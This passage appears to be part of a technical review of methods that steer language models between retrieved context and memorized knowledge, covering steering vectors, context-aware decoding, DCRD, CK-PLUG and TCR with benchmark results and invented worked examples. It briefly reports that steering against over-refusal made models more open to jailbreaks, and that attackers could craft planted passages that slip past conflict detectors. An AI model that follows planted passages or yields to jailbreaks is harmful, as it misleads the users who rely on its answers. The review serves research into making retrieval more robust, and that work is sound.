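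The distractor score counts only matches with the original answer, so it doesn't distinguish a model that answers "Kentucky" from one that gives some other answer or stops making sense. Scores without a passage stayed stable, which makes general damage less likely, but counting the answers taken from the distractor or testing random vectors of the same length would give more direct evidence.

### Why a push towards context strengthens distractors

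Each training example either includes a passage that answers the question or includes no passage. A direction that represents "use any text present" would fit both kinds. No example includes a passage that the model should ignore, so nothing in the training distinguishes Duke in 1994 from Kentucky in 1996.

Suppose the model gives Arkansas a score of 4 in both cases, and steering adds 2 to any answer found in the passage:

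| Passage | Arkansas | Passage's team, unsteered | Passage's team, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke won in 1994 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Kentucky won in 1996 | 4 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

The edit produces the intended answer in the first case and an error in the second. Adding only 1.2 would give 4.2 and 3.7, so the model would answer both correctly by the test's standard. But the right strength depends on the gap between the scores, which varies by question and model. A model may also have this weakness even without steering. Niu and colleagues found that any word becomes more probable when it appears in the prompt, and the unsteered Qwen model's accuracy fell from 42 to 25 per cent with a distractor.

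In a parallel experiment, Goyal and Daumé steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests. The models still refused most plainly harmful ones, but they became more vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safeguards). In Qwen's activations, harmful requests with a jailbreak prefix were close to harmless requests, so a vector that increases compliance with harmless requests also affects the jailbreaks. Distractors may overlap with useful passages in the same way, but Goyal and Daumé don't report this analysis for them.

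Steering a model to rely more on all its context can still help when all the text is relevant. Yang and colleagues built a steering vector to counter the bias towards the first document, and compared it with one that increases reliance on context in general. On questions about facts that change over time, the general vector left little room for improvement. They attribute this to the task, which requires using every dated document.

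Preserving recall also depends on how the vector is built. Lou and colleagues built theirs by contrasting questions with and without a passage, using no extra examples to protect recall. On questions that Llama had answered correctly without a conflicting passage, steering towards the context lowered accuracy to between 85.5 and 91.7 per cent, depending on the dataset.

### Decoding with and without the passage

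A developer can also change the output probabilities and leave the activations alone, as context-aware decoding (CAD) does. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, combine the logits $z$ from a run with the context $c$ and question $x$ with those from a run with only the question. If $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, CAD chooses the next token from

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\, z(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t}) - \alpha\, z(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

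With $\alpha = 0$ this is ordinary decoding. A larger $\alpha$ favours tokens whose scores rise when the context is present.

This rule can give a distracting word the highest score, as the following invented logits for $\alpha = 1$ show. The question asks for the capital of Poland. The first passage is false, and the second states that Warsaw, the capital of Poland, lies on the Vistula.

| Passage | Token | With passage | Without passage | CAD |
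|---|---|---|---|---|
| London is the capital | London | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| London is the capital | Warsaw | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Warsaw lies on the Vistula | Warsaw | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Warsaw lies on the Vistula | Vistula | 5 | 1 | 9 |

CAD changes the first answer from Warsaw to London, as intended. With the second passage, ordinary decoding gives the correct answer, Warsaw, but CAD gives Vistula because the passage raised Vistula's score more than Warsaw's. Warsaw already had a high score from memory, and CAD penalizes it by subtracting the score each word gets without the passage.

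In the original tests, CAD raised LLaMA-30B's exact-match score from 9.6 to 37.7 per cent on NQ-Swap and from 23.8 to 34.0 per cent on unaltered Natural Questions passages. The only losses were in FLAN-T5, whose instruction tuning had included Natural Questions. Its 11-billion-parameter version fell from 85.5 to 82.5 per cent on the unaltered passages.

Later tests found larger losses. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* compares CAD with three methods that vary the correction. COIECD applies different rules depending on changes in entropy, AdaCAD sets the correction's strength according to how much the two outputs diverge, and DCRD, the paper's own method, uses attention to predict whether a conflict exists. The table shows Llama-3-8B's accuracy as judged by GPT-4o. ConflictKG is a new set of 4,466 questions with generated passages,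 some true and some false.

| Method | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | NQ-Swap | ConflictKG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 67.4 | 87.2 | 88.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 |
| CAD | 51.0 | 72.6 | 55.8 | 56.0 | 68.4 |
| COIECD | 68.4 | 86.9 | 87.5 | 52.1 | 70.3 |
| AdaCAD | 65.2 | 87.1 | 86.3 | 58.3 | 77.5 |
| DCRD | 73.4 | 88.9 | 88.0 | 65.3 | 79.5 |

CAD helped on NQ-Swap but lowered Llama-3-8B's score on TriviaQA by about 33 points. On the ConflictKG questions without a conflict, it raised the scores of the two Llama 2 models by 3.9 and 1.6 points, but lowered Llama-3-8B's by 6.8 and Mistral-7B's by 53.0. Most of the average 13.6-point loss that the paper reports therefore comes from Mistral.

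### Detecting a conflict before acting

DCRD uses ordinary decoding when its classifier predicts no conflict. Otherwise it applies the CAD formula with a strength that changes at each token:

$$\alpha_{\text{adj}} = \frac{\alpha}{1 + \lambda \hat{s}}$$

Here $\hat{s}$ is supposed to measure how closely the model follows the context. With the published settings ($\alpha = \lambda = 1$), the strength stays between 0.5 and 1, so the correction remains fairly strong whenever the classifier predicts a conflict. The paper's formula for $\hat{s}$ contradicts the paper's description of it. As printed, $\hat{s}$ rises when the model attends more to the text it has generated, so the correction would weaken as the model attends less to the context.

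For Llama-2-7B on ConflictKG, accuracy was 66.0 per cent with ordinary decoding, 77.5 with CAD, 78.6 with the varying strength alone and 81.1 with the classifier added. CAD alone thus achieved most of the gain over ordinary decoding on this mixed set. On questions without a conflict, accuracy rose from 78.1 to 87.3 per cent, which the paper attributes to the classifier sending questions to ordinary decoding. Those questions can't score higher than they would under ordinary decoding, so the gain must come from questions that the classifier wrongly flagged as conflicts.

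The classifier was correct 84.7 per cent of the time on ConflictKG. When the researchers trained it on NQ-Swap instead, the system's accuracy on ConflictKG fell to 76.9 per cent, slightly below CAD's 77.5, although the paper states that the transferred version still beat existing methods. When the researchers inserted 30 per cent noisy contexts, DCRD lost 0.1 per cent, compared with 1.1 for ordinary decoding and 3.4 for CAD. DCRD took 0.96 seconds per question, about twice as long as CAD.

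CK-PLUG, from *Parameters vs. Context* (2025), looks for a conflict at each token without a trained classifier. It measures the change in entropy $H$ when the passage is added:

$$\mathrm{CG} = H\big(p(x \mid q)\big) - H\big(p(x \mid c, q)\big)$$

A negative value means that the passage made the model less certain. CK-PLUG then replaces the ordinary scores with a mixture, which simplifies to

$$(2\alpha - 1)\log p(x \mid q) + (1-\alpha)\log p(x \mid c, q)$$

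With $\alpha = 1$, only the prediction from memory remains. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the tokens keep their ordinary ranking, and lower values favour tokens that the passage made more probable. On altered Natural Questions passages, Llama-3-8B normally gave the context answer in 43.9 per cent of cases and the memorized answer in 34.1 per cent. With $\alpha = 0$, it gave the context answer in 63.5 per cent and the memorized answer in 7.3 per cent. With $\alpha = 1$, these shares were 22.5 and 57.6 per cent.

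CK-PLUG's automatic mode sets $\alpha$ to the entropy with the passage divided by the sum of the entropies with and without it. If the entropy is 1.0 without the passage and 1.5 with it, $\alpha$ is 0.6. But CK-PLUG acts only when the passage has raised the entropy, so with a threshold of zero the automatic $\alpha$ is always above 0.5, which pushes the model towards memory. This mode therefore can't correct a model that confidently ignores a good document. It also doesn't act when a planted passage makes the model more confident.

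Across four models, the automatic mode raised accuracy by 0.6 to 3.6 points on Natural Questions and HotpotQA with ordinary retrieved passages. Scores fell by at most 1.4 points in two models on fact verification and in two on completing factual relations, although the abstract describes the improvements as consistent.

Other adaptive methods, such as SPARK, which also appears under the title *SHIFT* (2026), learn when to intervene. Li and colleagues acknowledge that what SPARK learns depends on the conflicts and rewards used in training, and that they have not yet tested it widely with noisy retrieval, partial evidence or contradictions across several steps. The probe in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* also makes intervention more selective, but the method still assumes that the document is right.

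*Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, TCR, that also considers the model's own knowledge. TCR uses two text encoders to compare the question with the passage, one for subject matter and one for factual consistency. A third signal estimates whether the model can answer without the passage. Small trained networks convert these signals into vectors placed before the prompt. Compared with prompting, TCR reduced the rate at which misleading text overrode a correct answer by 29.3 percentage points.

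### Comparisons with prompting and training

Prompting is the easiest alternative because it needs no access to the model's internals. *SI-FACT* (2025) describes two common forms, an instruction to answer from the context and the question about Bob's opinion. The second often matched or beat ContextFocus on ConFiQA. Context-DPO training combined with the same prompt did better still, but *FaithfulRAG* (2025) reports that the results of fine-tuning are often hard to transfer to another model.

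ConFiQA measures only agreement with false passages. Ye and colleagues compared several kinds of method on resistance to irrelevant text, using Llama-3-8B and injecting 30 per cent distractors. The table shows the loss in exact-match score:

| Method | Kind | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Instruction | 18.4 |
| KAFT | Fine-tuning | 16.7 |
| IRCAN | Stronger context neurons | 12.3 |
| RAAT | Adversarial training | 9.5 |
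| TCR | Conflict signals before the prompt | 7.2 |
| TCR and RAAT | Both | 6.1 |

Strengthening context neurons did less harm here than prompting or KAFT, so an internal method isn't always the most vulnerable to distractors. But the table gives only losses, and a method that starts with a lower score has less to lose, so the table doesn't show which method was most accurate with distractors present. Of the methods used on their own, the two that lost least were designed to deal with unreliable text.

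Lou and colleagues compared internal edits, including their own vector, with CK-PLUG on seven tasks that use documents, conversations or rules. On RGB, the vector added 20 points to Llama-3.1-8B's score, while CK-PLUG added 9. On CRAG, which uses real search results, the vector added 2.1 points and CK-PLUG added 1.4. CK-PLUG beat the vector on the LongMemEval conversations in Llama and Qwen, although the table prints the vector's scores in bold. JUICE lowered 23 of the 28 scores across the four models. The comparison didn't include a prompt that stresses the context, so it's unclear how much of the vector's gain an instruction would have achieved.

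### How much control the internal methods give

The best argument for internal control is that small edits reliably work on the tests researchers designed them for. Editing a few attention heads or a single direction changes many answers, and some of these edits also work on text or facts they weren't fitted to. Lou and colleagues fitted a direction to terse false statements and found that it also worked on coherent false passages about the same facts. They also fitted directions to six kinds of fact in CounterFact, such as religion, occupation and sport, and each direction affected answers about the other kinds.

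Steering also allows degrees of control, which fine-tuning usually doesn't. As Lou and colleagues increased the steering strength, the overall share of answers moved smoothly from one source to the other. One response passed through mixed answers on the way. But a smooth average doesn't mean that each answer changes smoothly, and some of their examples never reached the intended source.

The settings for these edits have to be chosen again for each model. For difference-in-means vectors that improve faithfulness, Goyal and Daumé used a strength of 4 in Llama-3.1-8B, 1 in Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-2B, and 5 in Llama-3.2-3B, although the paper gives a search range of 0.5 to 4. In their work on key paths, Zhang and colleagues chose layer 28 and a strength of 0.9 for Gemma-2-9B on MacNoise, but layer 18 and a strength of 1.2 for Llama-3-8B. The edits also used different features, so a developer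 who changes models has to repeat most of the work.

The gains are usually smaller outside constructed conflicts, as the CRAG results show. Most tests also use short factual questions, where a researcher can label one answer as context and another as memory. A report that combines ten documents may mix supported claims, memorized background and reasonable inferences in one paragraph, so answering a larger share of short questions from context is weak evidence that a model will write a faithful report. Bae and colleagues also found that success varied greatly between factual questions and code.

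Adjusting the strength of internal control doesn't determine whether a document deserves trust. An accurate passage about a new law and a planted passage that misstates it can both contradict what the model has memorized, so a conflict detector can flag both. In Goyal and Daumé's main test, a model succeeds when it repeats a false passage.

Entropy and recall can help a little in choosing between the document and the model's memory. If the model reliably recalls a fact, a claim that contradicts it deserves more suspicion. But a model can be confident about a fact that has changed, and a well-written falsehood can also make it confident. Better evidence comes from outside the activations, such as who published the document, when, and whether independent sources agree. A RAG system could use that information to decide which way to steer, but the result's dependability would then rest on that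 judgment as well as on the steering.

### Estimating the failure rate

Ye and colleagues give a formula that shows what a developer would have to measure. Let $\rho$ be the share of questions with bad retrieved text, $m$ the rate at which the detector misses it, and $f$ the rate of false alarms on good text. Let $\varepsilon$ be the error rate on good text without an alarm, $\beta$ the error rate after any alarm, and $\zeta$ the error rate when the detector misses bad text. The overall error rate is then

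$$P(\text{error}) = (1-\rho)\big[(1-f)\,\varepsilon + f\beta\big] + \rho\big[(1-m)\,\beta + m\zeta\big]$$

With invented values of $f = 0.10$, $m = 0.15$, $\varepsilon = 0.10$, $\beta = 0.15$ and $\zeta = 0.60$, the system fails on 11.6 per cent of questions if one question in ten has bad text, and on 16.1 per cent if half do. If the detector also misses 40 per cent of the bad text because the documents come from an unfamiliar field, the failure rate rises to 21.8 per cent.

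The formula assumes each of these rates is the same for every question. The reproductions make that doubtful, since wording, the kind of fact and even irrelevant filler can change which source a model uses. An attacker can also look for passages the detector misses, which would raise $m$ above its value on any fixed test. An operator therefore can't rely on a benchmark score for the failure rate of a particular service, and would have to measure it on that service's own questions and documents, and again when either changes.

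Access also limits who could use these methods. Even CAD and CK-PLUG, which don't change the activations, need token probabilities from runs with and without the passage. Goyal and Daumé tested models of up to 8 billion parameters and consider prompting the most accessible and effective option for closed models. Most of the evidence here comes from benchmarks on open models of similar size, so it doesn't establish how well steering would work in a large commercial system.
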